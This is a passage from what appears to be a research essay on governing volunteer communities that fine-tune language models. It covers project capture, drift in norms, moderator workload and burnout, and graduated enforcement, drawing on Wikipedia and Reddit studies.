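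The two replies in each pair express opposite values, so the method avoids the weakness that Bhatia and colleagues found in ordinary preference data. It also needs no ideological volunteers, because another model writes the replies. Fine-tuning a model of about this size can take only minutes, as the Bielik experiment showed, so a lack of money or staff no longer stops a group from giving a model an ideology.

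Making a partisan model is easy, so a group that captures an existing community probably wants the community's reputation. An established project has users and some claim to speak for people, while a new variant from an unknown account has neither. The group that took over Croatian Wikipedia could have started its own nationalist encyclopedia, but fewer people would have read it, and those who did would have known it was nationalist.

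For the same reason, we should not call every partisan model captured. If a team openly builds a conservative or socialist chatbot, its contributors know what they are working on and its users can choose something else. A team that hides its purpose may still mislead users, but that is deception by the owners, not a takeover. In a captured project, people contributed on the understanding that they would share in the decisions, and a smaller group took that power away.

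The two kinds of model could give identical answers, so we cannot distinguish them by testing. Evidence of capture has to come from the project's records: who could upload, who lost access and why, which votes the leaders ignored, and whether the published data matches what they used. The tuning experiments are not evidence of capture either, because the researchers already controlled the models they changed. They show that a group that captured a project could retune its model, but not how often anyone has used tuning against a community.

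### Safeguards

Serbian Wikipedia's open promotion suggests that a project should share power early, before there is much to fight over. For a model project, this means giving several people the right to publish and having a known way for contributors to join them. But copying Serbian Wikipedia's one-month rule exactly would be reckless, because a newcomer with upload rights could replace the whole model overnight, while others can see and undo a bad wiki administrator's changes. It would be safer to let people review data soon after they join, make them wait longer to publish weights, and require two people to approve each release.

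Removal procedures matter most when a leader has stopped listening to the community. A volunteer interviewed by Kharazian and colleagues described a Wikipedia edition where any member can start a process that makes an administrator stand for re-election. A model project could adopt the same rule, but a leader whose personal account owned the repository could ignore the vote. The project therefore needs a shared account with several owners, at least one of whom has promised to carry out the result.

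Any such vote also needs rules about who can take part. Serbia's minimum period of activity is a sensible model, though it probably offers less protection now that a language model can write months of plausible contributions for a fake account. It also excludes occasional contributors, in communities where a few heavy contributors already have too much influence.

Group-aware consensus does not solve the problem of fake accounts and may make it worse. Suppose 20 fake accounts always vote together and the Polis software treats them as a separate opinion group. If they all disagree with a statement, the estimate for their group is 1/22, or about 0.05. The software multiplies the groups' estimates, so the statement's score cannot exceed 0.05, however popular the statement is with everyone else. The 20 accounts could therefore veto every rule in a community of thousands.

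Mixed membership gives a project people willing to object when one faction goes too far. A project can encourage this mix by recruiting from more than one community and not filling every senior role from the same chat group. It can also keep critics from leaving by recording their objections and, where the disagreement is real, publishing a separate variant for them.

Croatian Wikipedia's checkusers show why investigators should be independent of a community's leaders. In a community fine-tuning project, the equivalent investigators are the people who test new versions for changes in values, and they should not owe their position to the people who train the model. Checkusers' data is private and therefore hard for others to verify, but testers can publish their questions, settings and results so that anyone with the weights can repeat the test. They should compare each version with a fixed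 early version as well as with its predecessor, because a group could otherwise shift the model gradually through changes that are each too small to distinguish from noise.

An outside appeal body is the last resort. Croatian editors could complain to the wider Wikimedia community, but for years their complaints led to discussion without a remedy. A useful appeal body needs people who understand the language and the dispute, a deadline for deciding, and the means to enforce its decision. A university, a charity or another volunteer project could serve as this body for a model community if it co-owned the repository and kept copies of the data and earlier weights. It could then restore a banned member's access or put back an older version. The project should give it these powers at the start, because a group that has already taken over is unlikely to agree to them.

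## How norms drift in communities and in successive model versions

A community with honest leaders and fair elections can still end up with a model that its founders would have rejected. Suppose its guidelines tell volunteers to explain both sides of any "disputed" moral question. Over the years, members' standards may drift so that they regard fewer questions as disputed. The dataset can also become more one-sided while members' standards stay the same, for instance if a prolific contributor joins. And the model can change after the community releases it, when a stranger fine-tunes it for another purpose and someone else builds on the result. Because these changes have different causes, a community has to look for them in different places.

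### How a rule changes meaning while its wording stays the same

Under Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" rule, editors are supposed to represent fairly and proportionately all significant views that reliable sources have published. They still have to decide which sources are reliable and how much space a minority view deserves. Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, followed 63 English Wikipedia articles over time and found that editors kept the rule but came to interpret it differently. Early versions of the articles lent credence to conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, while later versions debunked them.

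Steinsson attributes the change mainly to editors leaving. Editors sympathetic to fringe views tended to lose early disputes. The winners gained standing, while many of the losers became discouraged and left or received sanctions, which made the next dispute easier for the winning side. In a sample of votes on fringe topics, editors on the losing side later left Wikipedia at a higher rate than those on the winning side.

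A small imbalance can also grow quickly through gradual departures, without a fork that takes away many opponents at once. For example, a project might start with 55 members in one camp and 45 in the other. If the larger camp wins every dispute, and 2% of the winning camp and 10% of the losing camp leave each time, about 45 and 16 members remain after ten disputes. The majority has grown from 55% to 74% without anyone changing their mind, so a survey asking members whether their views had changed would miss the shift.

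This process needs stable camps, victories that bring a lasting advantage, and members who can easily leave. Leaving is certainly easy in volunteer model projects. Most readers would call the change on English Wikipedia an improvement, although one of the site's founders has disavowed it. But nothing in the process favours the better side, and Croatian Wikipedia published far-right history under the same core rules. Steinsson's detailed evidence comes from one encyclopedia, so it shows that departures can change a community's norms but not how often they do.

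### Correcting the text and correcting the writer

Communities try to resist drift by correcting members who break the norms. Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein (2018), in *Mind Your POV*, tested whether this works on English Wikipedia, where editors can put a banner on an article saying its neutrality is disputed. They counted words from ten lists associated with biased writing. For about 1,700 articles, they compared the trends over the 40 revisions before and the 40 after the banner appeared. For 4,378 editors whose writing someone had corrected for neutrality, they compared up to 40 contributions before the correction with up to 40 after it.

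The table shows how the use of each list changed. The label "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Word list, with examples | Articles with a banner | Corrected editors |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's "words to watch" (notable, fortunately) | −5.4% | −1.9% (n.s.) |
| Hedges (seems, unclear) | −3.9% | −3.9% (n.s.) |
| Assertive verbs (allege, claim) | −6.1% | −3.3% (n.s.) |
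| Positive words (inspire, super) | −7.7% | −7.0% |
| Negative words (foolish, weak) | −4.6% | −13.5% |
| Factives (regret, odd) | +0.9% (n.s.) | −0.1% (n.s.) |
| Implicatives (avoid, refrain) | −3.8% | +0.2% (n.s.) |
| Reporting verbs (praise, dispute) | −1.9% | −1.9% (n.s.) |
| Strong subjectives (celebrate, dishonor) | −8.7% | −9.0% |
| Weak subjectives (widely, unstable) | −3.0% | −5.6% |

Biased language fell on nine of the ten word lists for articles, but on only four for editors. Pavalanathan and colleagues conclude that the system improves articles without teaching editors to write neutrally. The contrast is less sharp than that, because hedges and reporting verbs fell by the same percentage for articles and editors, yet only the article results were significant. An editor's contributions are often short, so their word counts vary a lot, whereas successive revisions of an article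 share nearly all their text. The regression for articles appears to treat these near-copies as separate evidence, which would make its results look more certain than they are.

The study also has no comparison group. People add a banner when an article looks bad, and they correct an editor who has just written something slanted, so some improvement would probably follow even without the banner or correction. The lists measure only tone, and an article can use sober language throughout while giving a denier's death toll the same weight as a historian's.

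Experienced editors (those with at least 250 edits) used fewer words from eight of the lists. But correction had the same effect on them as on newer editors, or a smaller one. They may have learned the house style in some other way, or people who disliked it may have left before reaching 250 edits, which could produce the same pattern. Correction did not seem to drive newer editors away, since they edited more afterwards. However, this part of the study covered only people who had made at least ten edits in the previous two months, so it missed anyone who gave up after one bad experience.

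This suggests that moderators of a fine-tuning dataset should not expect it to stay clean once they have cleaned it. If they fix a slanted example but its contributor keeps writing the same way, the next batch will need the same fixes.

### Politically mixed teams

Mixed membership may do more to prevent drift than correcting individuals does. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) based on how much text they had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They measured how polarised an article's editors were by the variance of their scores. A program developed by Wikimedia's researchers graded the articles on a six-step quality scale.

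More polarised teams had better articles, after adjusting for length, number of edits, number of editors and editing experience. For political articles, a one-unit increase in variance multiplied the odds of a higher grade by almost 19. The multiplier was about 2 for social issues and slightly under 2 for science.

The figure of 19 is for a one-unit increase in variance, the largest possible on this scale. That is the difference between a team whose members all have the same score and a team split evenly between −1 and +1. Across all editors of political articles, the variance was only 0.04. If the regression used the raw variance, as the paper's wording suggests, an increase of 0.04 multiplies the odds by 18.57^0.04, or about 1.12, which is a worthwhile but much more modest improvement.

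The political scores are also rough. Shi and colleagues surveyed editors to check them, but the comparison with party identification covered just 28 Americans, and the correlation was 0.35. Editors choose what to work on, so those willing to work with opponents may simply be better editors. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that randomly assembled teams might not show the same benefit.

The discussion pages make it more plausible that polarisation really helped. Polarised teams had longer but less abusive arguments, kept to fewer subjects, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. Where one side dominated, lone dissenters described bitter conflicts that often ended in bans.

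A model project would have to work harder than Wikipedia to keep its membership mixed. Wikipedia publishes one article on each topic per language, so anyone who wants to influence what its readers learn about climate change has to work with opponents. People who oppose a model's direction can fork it instead.

Separate communities can also grow more alike. *Converging “Truths”?* compares accounts of historic battles in different language editions of Wikipedia. Early versions differed widely, and those in the winners' languages were closer to the average of more than 50 languages. The differences later shrank. This is partly a result of the method, which measures each version's distance from an average of the 2020 articles, so an article's later versions will tend to be closer to that average. But numerical facts about the battles converged too. The common account may still favor the winners,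 though, if it began closer to their version.

### Early rules are hard to change

A natural response to this drift is to write norms down. In *Rules and Rule-Making in the Five Largest Wikipedias*, Hwang and Shaw (2022) traced 780 rule pages in the English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish editions through 2020. Most rules date from the first few years. After that, changes to them became rarer and smaller, and in most editions activity moved from the rule pages to their discussion pages.

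Communities also copy each other's rules. Japanese Wikipedia created 29 rules in its first year, and at least 16 of them began as translations of English ones. But copying did not keep the editions aligned. By the end of 2020, 221 of the 780 pages covered rules that all five editions had, while 259 covered rules found in only one. Hwang and Shaw matched rules using the links between equivalent pages, so missing links may explain some of that gap. Communities can also apply a shared rule differently, and *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) warns researchers that language communities interpret neutrality in somewhat different ways.

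Growth can force a community to revise its rules. Hwang and Shaw cite research on NoSleep, a Reddit community that suddenly gained many users. It narrowed the scope of its rules and spelled them out more fully for the newcomers.

Very few people may decide which rules count. In *Templates and sovereignty*, Jankowski, Celis Bueno and colleagues (2026) examined 15 rules in the Arabic, Dutch, English, French and Spanish editions. A banner at the top of a rule's page shows whether the rule is an official policy, a guideline or only a proposal. For ten of the 15 rules, 32 users made all the decisions about this status. About half of the rules reached their final status within a year of the first edit, often long before editors had settled what the rule should say. A new editor who sees the banner will probably assume that the community agreed to the rule.

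Jankowski and colleagues argue that these users determined the consensus instead of reflecting it. That may be too harsh, because other editors could have objected and perhaps had no reason to. The 15 rules are also not a random sample. But silence in 2006 isn't evidence of what people who joined in 2016 thought, and by then the banner discouraged them from reopening the question. Spanish Wikipedia handled this better for one of its rules by linking the banner to the vote that made the rule official.

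A new model project will probably borrow its guidelines too. If it copies OpenAssistant's, it also adopts that project's idea of a good answer, which may be hard to revise later. A review date for each guideline would make revision easier. Fixed wording does little to prevent drift anyway, since English Wikipedia's neutrality rule survived while its meaning changed.

### When the dataset changes and the rules do not

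Ordinary administrative rules affect what a dataset contains. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022) gives the example of copyrighted images. English Wikipedia accepts some under fair use, so it has many company logos and film posters that other editions lack, and a dataset built from it will contain them too. Editions also disagree about which sources are reliable, which affects the points of view their articles can include.

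Norms that differ between communities can also change within one community over time. Reviewers might become stricter about sources, or the only reviewer of Swahili answers might leave. Researchers do not yet seem to have followed a volunteer fine-tuning dataset long enough to measure such changes.

Drift is easy to miss in a community's full dataset. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, divided evenly between two viewpoints, and the community adds 1,000 a month, of which 700 favour one side. After five months, that side has 57% of the dataset, which looks close to balanced. But if the community trains its next version only on the new material, the split is 70:30, and experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may exaggerate it. Counting each month's additions separately would reveal the imbalance in the first month.

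The model can also influence its own future training data. When volunteers use the current version to draft answers, its values enter the dataset, including any it learned from a teacher model.

### What changes down a lineage

Once a community publishes a model, it has little control over what others build from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examines the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Many variants have a tag that names the model they came from, and the paper uses these tags to build family trees and compare each variant's recorded traits with its parent's.

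The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child model pairs. Most changes were from the restrictive licences of models such as Gemma and Llama towards permissive ones such as MIT, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. Gemma's licence, for example, prohibits using the model for sexual chatbots, while the MIT licence has no such restriction. A developer who limits how a model may be used therefore cannot assume that the licences of later generations will include those limits.

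Documentation also became thinner. On Hugging Face, a "model card" describes what a model is for, how its makers trained it and what its limits are. On average, a variant's card was about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30% of variants had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Some of this is because companies can have documentation teams, while hobbyists write cards in their spare time.

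For value skews, the change in languages is the most important. Laufer and colleagues measured it for each pair as

change = 1 − (number of languages both models list / number of languages either model lists)

If a parent model lists English, Hindi, Arabic and Spanish and its variant lists only English, the change is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Variants usually listed far fewer languages than their parents, and the overall shift was strongly towards English.

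They calculated the direction by counting a move from each dropped language to each language that the variant listed. The example above therefore gives three moves towards English, and a variant that kept only Hindi would give three moves towards Hindi. Longer lists can add more moves, so they count more in the result. The result mainly shows that people who shorten a long list tend to keep English, not that they are turning Hindi models into English ones.

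The tags cannot show whether variants bring back the skew that a community has removed, because publishers wrote them and nobody tested the models. A variant labelled "English" may still handle Hindi as well as its parent does. Language and values are also different things, and Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking a question in the local language barely brought the answers closer to local opinion.

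Later fine-tuning can still undo a correction. Someone who fine-tunes a corrected Hindi model on English data has no particular reason to check its Hindi answers, and the Bielik experiment showed that training meant for one population can make answers worse for another. I expect some corrections to disappear this way, but counting them would require asking each parent model and its variants the same value questions in every language the parent supported.

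Laufer and colleagues found that two variants of the same model had more similar records than a variant and its parent. They infer that variants change in a common direction, since we would expect the opposite if the changes were random. Some of the similarity may arise because fine-tuning software adds standard text to the records it creates, and because variants of the same model can share a tag naming their parent, which is missing from the parent's own record.

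An average over all variants is also a poor guide to the ones people use. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with about 2.67 million models on Hugging Face in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were old enough and large enough for the study, 93% had fewer than two likes. Among the rest, popular models had longer model cards and more code examples than unpopular ones. Documentation may therefore be thinnest for models whose cards few people would read. But a long card can leave out everything a community would want to know about values, and the study does not show that good documentation makes a model popular.

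### How a community could notice drift

Wikipedia's volunteers can correct drift continuously because every edit is visible and they can undo one sentence without touching the rest of the article. A model's maintainers can't undo one change in isolation. If they return to an earlier version, they lose every other improvement made since. Each new training run can also change answers on subjects nobody meant to touch, so they have to measure the model's values again after each run.

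For this, a community needs records that let it compare like with like:

| What may drift | What to log | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Members' norms | Each decision to accept or reject an example, with the reason; who joins and who leaves | The same old submissions, at regular intervals |
| The dataset | Contributor, language, date and viewpoint of the examples in each batch | The balance of each new batch as well as the total |
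| The lineage | The exact parent version, data, training settings and merges | The same value questions, in every language the parent supported |

A project could retest its members' norms with little effort. Every six months, it could mix 50 old submissions in with the new ones without telling the moderators which are which. If the moderators accepted 40 of the 50 in January but only 30 in July, their standards have changed, regardless of what newcomers have been submitting. The project should also give members who leave a chance to say why, since it won't otherwise hear their objections.

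Comparing each release of the model with a fixed early version guards against accidental drift as well as a slow takeover. Suppose each release moves the model 0.01 further from the target population, and the test can detect only changes of 0.05 or more. Comparing each release with the previous one would never detect the drift, but comparing it with the original would detect it at the fifth release. The project should also keep some questions private until after the test, because published questions can end up in the training data.

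People's values change, so even a model that stays the same can develop a skew relative to them. New waves of the World Values Survey come years apart, so a community may need to run its own smaller survey in between.

Nobody can make strangers test their variants, but the original community can publish its questions and scoring code with the model so that testing takes little effort. It can also test the most downloaded variants itself. Most variants have hardly any users, so checking a dozen popular ones after each major release would probably cover much of the use.

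## Volunteer labour, burnout and upkeep

Retesting moderators, logging decisions and checking popular variants all take time, and volunteers are not paid for it. Most volunteers join to write examples or train models rather than to read complaints. Whether a community can keep a model's values corrected therefore depends partly on how long it can find people to do the duller work.

### How much work moderators do

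Volunteer moderators run Reddit's thousands of topic communities, called subreddits. They write rules, remove posts, ban members, explain their decisions and hear appeals. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) examined private logs from over 900 moderators and concluded that counting only the actions outsiders can see drastically underestimates the work.

In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022), the same three researchers estimated what it would cost to pay for it. Their logs came from 126 subreddits and covered 142 days on average. A log records when a moderator finished an action but not how long it took, so they used the time since that moderator's previous action, provided it was no more than 60 seconds. After a longer gap, they substituted the moderator's median time for that kind of action. They then fitted a regression to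 378 active moderators, which predicted daily working time from public figures such as how many official comments a moderator posted. Applying the regression to all 21,522 active moderators gave a total of 466 hours a day. For the wage, they took the median rate of 31 American freelancers who offered similar services on the website UpWork:

466 hours × 365 days × $20 = $3.4 million a year

The estimate of hours is probably too low, because the logs leave out private messages and discussions among moderators. But the $3.4 million figure also depends on the wage, so it is not a minimum. The same work would cost $1.0 million at $6 an hour, the median for freelancers in the Philippines, and $4.4 million at $26 an hour, the American mean.

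The 466 hours average out to 78 seconds a day per active moderator, but half of the moderators in the logs spent 10 seconds a day or less, and the busiest 10% did 68% of the work. Workloads were also very uneven within most of the larger teams, so a project with ten moderators may depend on one or two.

Moderators' own estimates are much higher. *Governing for Free* (Wang, Bulat and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 620 Reddit moderators, and more than half reported spending at least five hours a week on their community. Busy moderators may have been more likely to answer, and the survey estimates presumably include work that the logs miss.

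### Why moderators stop

In 2022, Angela Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study of why volunteer moderators quit. They traced burnout to conflict between moderators, lack of time and daily exposure to toxic behaviour, according to the university's School of Information in *Volunteer content moderators are likely to experience burnout, new study suggests* (2023). According to a later review of the research in *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026), their main finding was that moderators leave mostly because of conflict with each other, and less because of abusive users.

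This is plausible, because a moderator can ban an abusive stranger but has to keep working with a difficult colleague. It's also a bad sign for projects that correct value skews, because their moderators have to agree on acceptable answers about religion or the family, which even friends quarrel over.

However, burnout may not be the main reason a community runs short of moderators. In *Fueling Volunteer Growth*, Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues (2026) counted administrators in 284 language editions of Wikipedia from 2018 onwards. The number of active administrators rose in 51% of the editions and stayed level in another 33%. But among the 21 editions with the largest numbers of active administrators, it fell in 14, including the English, German and French ones. In those 14, the number of people losing administrator rights each year stayed fairly steady, and in ten, too few new administrators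 joined to replace those who left.

In late 2024, the researchers also surveyed administrators of six editions, and 805 of the 1,285 they contacted replied. Of these, 96% had experienced conflict and 69% reported abuse or harassment. Even so, 87% said they rarely or never thought of quitting, and 76% expected to be administrators two years later.

These figures describe people who stayed, so they understate how much conflict drives people away. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues interviewed seven former administrators, who mentioned lack of free time, conflict with other editors or administrators, and burnout. One had felt for months that they weren't doing enough. The researchers chose not to contact anyone who had left on bad terms, and former administrators who had become completely inactive did not reply. Their count of departures also misses exhausted administrators who have stopped working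 but not yet lost their formal rights, which can happen much later.

Recruitment still matters because a community can shrink even if departures never increase. For example, a community with 100 moderators that loses 8 and gains 5 each year will have 70 after ten years. It could stop the decline by recruiting three more people a year or by persuading three more to stay. Persuading people to stay may be harder, since a community can do little about a moderator's new job or new baby.

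Many qualified editors do not want to be administrators. The researchers surveyed 2,244 editors who met the formal requirements for the role, and 63% of those on English Wikipedia had little or no interest in it. Across all six editions, the most common reasons uninterested editors gave were a preference for editing (66%), the time the work would take (55%) and fear of conflict (35%). One former administrator called the selection process, in which other editors publicly question and vote on each candidate, "the worst week of my life", but few uninterested editors gave it as a reason.

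A model project will probably have the same difficulty, because reviewing other people's examples is less fun than writing them. It could let contributors try a few reviewing tasks before asking them to commit. Wikipedia offers few such trials, and Asikin-Garmager and colleagues think this leaves potential candidates with a poor idea of what the work is like.

How a community makes its rules may also affect moderators' motivation. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, moderators who made rules alone or in small groups felt the process was fairer and gave them more control. Those who involved the whole community identified with it more strongly. But each of the two statistical models explained less than 5% of the differences among moderators, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone quit. This is too little evidence to justify concentrating power among a few people, given the risk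 of capture.

### A form that reduced the workload

Software can remove some of the work. On Reddit, a banned user can appeal with a one-line message, and a moderator may then spend much longer looking into the case. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) presents a bot that sends the user a form to fill in. On the form, the user explains what they did, which rule they broke and how they would behave in future, and picks which of five comments the community should allow. Moderators see the appeal only after the user submits the form, and they still make every decision.

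For four months in 2022, the researchers tested the bot on r/pics, a subreddit with over 29 million members. When users appealed, the researchers randomly assigned them to the usual process or to the form.

| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Toxic appeals moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
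| Appeals moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

Moderators had 70% fewer appeals to read and granted almost as many. This is a good result for a form that typically took users less than five minutes. The difference between 48 and 42 granted appeals is not statistically significant, but the numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval includes the possibility that the form reduced successful appeals by about half. Some people with a good case may have given up, and the researchers suggest that users whose first language isn't English may have found the form harder.

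The moderators asked to use AppealMod for all appeals from then on. When Atreja and colleagues published their results, they had not yet agreed, partly because they had no plan to maintain and monitor it. The form had stopped working twice during the experiment.

A model project could use a similar form for complaints about biased answers, asking for the exact prompt, the full answer and the model version before a volunteer looks at the case. The form would probably discourage fewer careless complaints now than in 2022, since a chatbot can fill it in within seconds.

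### What AI assistance adds and removes

A community could also let a language model make some of the decisions. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a written policy and a post and returns a decision with an explanation. A small team could use it to screen thousands of contributions overnight.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that such systems should only assist human moderators. Anyone can edit the policy in a minute, but somebody then has to test how the edit changes the model's decisions. The model is also supposed to put its developer's instructions ahead of the community's. Moderators who no longer judge cases may lose their knowledge of the community and start rewording its rules to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues do not measure any of these effects. The loss of knowledge could be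 small if the model only sorts contributions and people still decide the difficult ones.

Moderators seem to prefer that arrangement. *Altruism as Infrastructure* cites interviews with 26 Facebook group moderators, who cared more about keeping the final decision than about a tool's accuracy.

AI screening is riskier for a project that corrects value skews, because the screening model has a skew of its own. If it tends to reject answers that defend arranged marriage, the dataset will lean the same way as the model the community is trying to correct, and the volunteers may never see the rejected answers. To catch this, they would need to read a random sample of the rejections as well as the acceptances.

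AI also creates new work by making bad contributions look good. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) examined GPT-4's replies to people seeking support in online health communities. The replies were most likely to follow explicit rules about conduct, such as respecting anonymity. But some followed the rules only superficially, in ways that could put the people asking for help at risk. A moderator who just checks replies against the rules would let these through.

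Moderators can't simply ban all chatbot-assisted writing either. In *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a moderator of a history subreddit said it would be perfectly acceptable for an expert to write an answer in German and translate it with ChatGPT, because the ideas would still be the expert's own. A dataset moderator has to distinguish such a contribution from one whose opinions also came from ChatGPT, and the finished text may not show the difference.

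### How OpenAssistant ended and how long Aya's volunteers stayed

OpenAssistant lasted less than a year. Its founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced in October 2023 that it was shutting down. Willison's *OpenAssistant is Completed* reports that the organisers declared it a success because other teams had trained on its dataset, but that they could no longer justify the overhead of running the infrastructure and moderation teams. They had expected enthusiasm to fade. The project's page on the website of its host, LAION, lists among its principles the need to release a first version quickly, "while we still have momentum".

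This was a decision about costs. It shows that attracting over 13,500 volunteers is not enough to keep a project going, but not that the volunteers had burned out. More contributors also mean more submissions to check and more accounts to manage.

Aya ran for about a year, but only a small fraction of its contributors took part throughout. Singh and colleagues report that contributors were active on five days on average. They tended to do a lot soon after joining and then less and less. The median language had 15 contributors, so five days each would come to 75 days of work, and some of those days may have consisted of a few minutes on a phone.

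Short stays are fine for writing examples, since a good answer remains good after its author has left, but they are a serious problem for moderation. Someone who reviews answers for five days has little time to learn the community's standards and no chance of noticing that those standards have drifted. A small group of Aya's contributors remained active over long periods, and a project would do well to recruit its moderators from such people.

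Recognition may keep volunteers working. After Aya's organisers added a quality score to the public leaderboard halfway through the project, contributions increased and answers got longer. However, there was no comparison group, and the guidelines encouraged longer answers.

### A labour budget

As a rough estimate, writing OpenAssistant's 161,443 messages and having nearly three people review each one would take about 625,000 tasks. If each task took one minute, volunteers would have spent about 10,400 hours, or nearly six person-years at roughly 1,800 working hours a year.

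One minute is too little time to write an answer that needs research, so the second row of the table assumes ten minutes for writing each message and one minute for each of the other tasks. The last column uses the $20 wage from the Reddit estimate.

| Assumption | Writing | Other tasks | Total | Person-years | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute for everything | 2,700 hours | 7,700 hours | 10,400 hours | 5.8 | $208,000 |
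| Ten minutes for writing | 26,900 hours | 7,700 hours | 34,600 hours | 19.2 | $693,000 |

Even the larger total is only about two and a half hours for each of the 13,500 volunteers, which is why crowdsourcing a dataset can work so well.

Neither total includes moderation, technical support or running the website. If moderators spent one minute checking every tenth task, that alone would take over 1,000 hours, or more than half a person-year. Moderation is also much harder to divide among thousands of people, because moderators need to know the rules and apply them consistently.

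### Why the work recurs

A community that finishes its dataset and trains its model will soon have more work to do, because users move to better base models, as the shift from Llama to Qwen shows. If the community keeps offering a corrected version of an old model, many users will prefer a more capable model that still has the skew.

A LoRA adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so when the base model is replaced, the community has to train a new adapter. Training it takes little compute, but volunteers then have to test the result in every language they care about. They may also need new data, because the new model may be skewed differently, and preference comparisons that balanced the old model could leave the new one lopsided.

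The workload depends heavily on how much of its old data a community can reuse. A hypothetical project covers five languages, with 2,000 examples in each, and moves to a new base model twice a year. For each new model, two people each read 300 test answers per language, at a minute per answer, which adds up to 100 hours a year. If the project has to replace 10% of its examples each time, at ten minutes per example, that adds 333 hours a year. The total is about eight hours a week, which a few committed volunteers could manage. If it has to replace all of its examples each time, the total rises to about 66 hours a week.

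Supervised fine-tuning data is therefore a better use of time than preference data for a community with few volunteers, because its effect depends less on the starting model. The community can also skip some model releases. An advice service for one town doesn't need the latest model as urgently as a general chatbot does.

### What can outlast the volunteers

A project can remain useful after it ends. Other teams could still use OpenAssistant's dataset after the project closed, and Aya's organisers released their dataset and the code for their website, so another group could resume the work. Someone who wants to train a more capable model on Malagasy answers can use Aya's examples without recruiting anybody.

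But an abandoned dataset slowly goes out of date. It records what its contributors thought when they wrote it, and nobody remains to correct mistakes or delete an example when its author asks. Old examples also can't show whether a new model treats Malagasy speakers' values fairly, so someone who knows the language and the people still has to test it.

Paid staff can take over much of the routine work, and both Wikipedia and Aya have had institutional support. In a community fine-tuning project, staff could run the servers, make backups, retrain the model and prepare the tests. Volunteers could then spend their limited time deciding which answers are acceptable, where their knowledge of the community matters most. Li and colleagues mention that some Reddit moderators have shown interest in asking the company to hire professional moderators to work alongside them.

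A host company can lose interest or cut the budget, and the staff who control the training runs could overrule the volunteers. A community should keep its own copies of the data, tests and weights, and agree with the host in advance on who decides what goes into the next version. It will also need at least a few volunteers who stay long enough to notice if the host breaks that agreement.

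## Enforcing rules in communities and on published models

A community needs someone to enforce its data standards, its limits on each person's contributions and its terms with a host. As long as contributors share a forum and a dataset, moderators can use the same methods as on Wikipedia or Reddit, but most of those methods stop working once the community publishes its model's weights.

### Monitoring and graduated sanctions

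The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight features that the lasting ones tended to have, two of which concern enforcement. The people who watched for rule-breaking were users or answered to the users, and penalties started small and increased for serious or repeated offences.

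Irrigation shows why this can work with little effort. Where farmers take turns drawing water, the next farmer in line has a strong reason to check that the current one stops on time, and is already there waiting. A small first fine is often enough because most people will keep a rule if they believe others keep it too. The fine shows the offender that someone noticed, without driving away a neighbour who cheated once in a dry year.

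A fine-tuning project could copy both features. Contributors could review each other's examples while writing their own. When someone submits slanted answers, a reviewer might first return the answers with an explanation, then require a second reviewer for that person's work, then suspend the person for a month, and impose a ban only if all this fails. The penalties must also apply to the people who impose them, which was impossible on Croatian Wikipedia while it had no procedure for removing administrators.

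The analogy is limited because copying a model doesn't use it up the way overgrazing uses up a pasture. Volunteers can exhaust their reviewers' time and their project's reputation, so the rules need to protect those. Ostrom's evidence also comes from comparing cases, mostly small communities whose members expected to remain neighbors. Aya's contributors were active for five days on average, and the threat of a heavier penalty next time does little to deter someone who won't return.

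### Posting the rules

Short-term members may still follow rules if they see them. J. Nathan Matias tested this in a Reddit science discussion community with about 13 million subscribers and published the results in 2019 as *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation through Social Norms in 2,190 Online Science Discussions*. Software randomly chose which new discussions would have a notice of the community's rules at the top. In discussions with the notice, newcomers' comments were more than 8 percentage points more likely to comply with the rules, and newcomer participation was 70% higher on average.

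The notice was assigned at random, so it very likely caused both changes. However, a comment counted as compliant if moderators let it stand, and they could presumably see the notice too. If the notice changed how strict they were, the compliance figure would include that effect.

The two effects also change moderators' workload in opposite directions. Suppose that without a notice, 30 of every 100 newcomer comments break the rules. With a notice, there are 170 comments, and if 22% of them break the rules, moderators have 37 to remove instead of 30, even though conversations are better on average. A notice reduces the number of removals only if fewer than about one comment in five would break the rules without it.

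For a dataset project, the notice belongs on the page where people write examples, and it should state the two or three rules that newcomers most often break. Trying this takes almost no effort, and a project could repeat Matias's experiment by showing the notice on a random half of its tasks.

Removing more content is a riskier way to raise standards. Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, used a language model to classify 1.89 million Reddit posts and comments in which members discussed their moderators. In most kinds of community, removing an additional 3 percentage points of content was associated with a 9-point increase in the negative share of that discussion. In news communities, however, strict enforcement was associated with a better opinion of moderators. The study adjusted for community size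 and topic, but strictness was not randomly assigned, and a quarrel within a community will increase both removals and complaints. Members also thought better of new moderators who had already been active in the community, which is another reason to recruit from regular contributors.

### When moderators disagree

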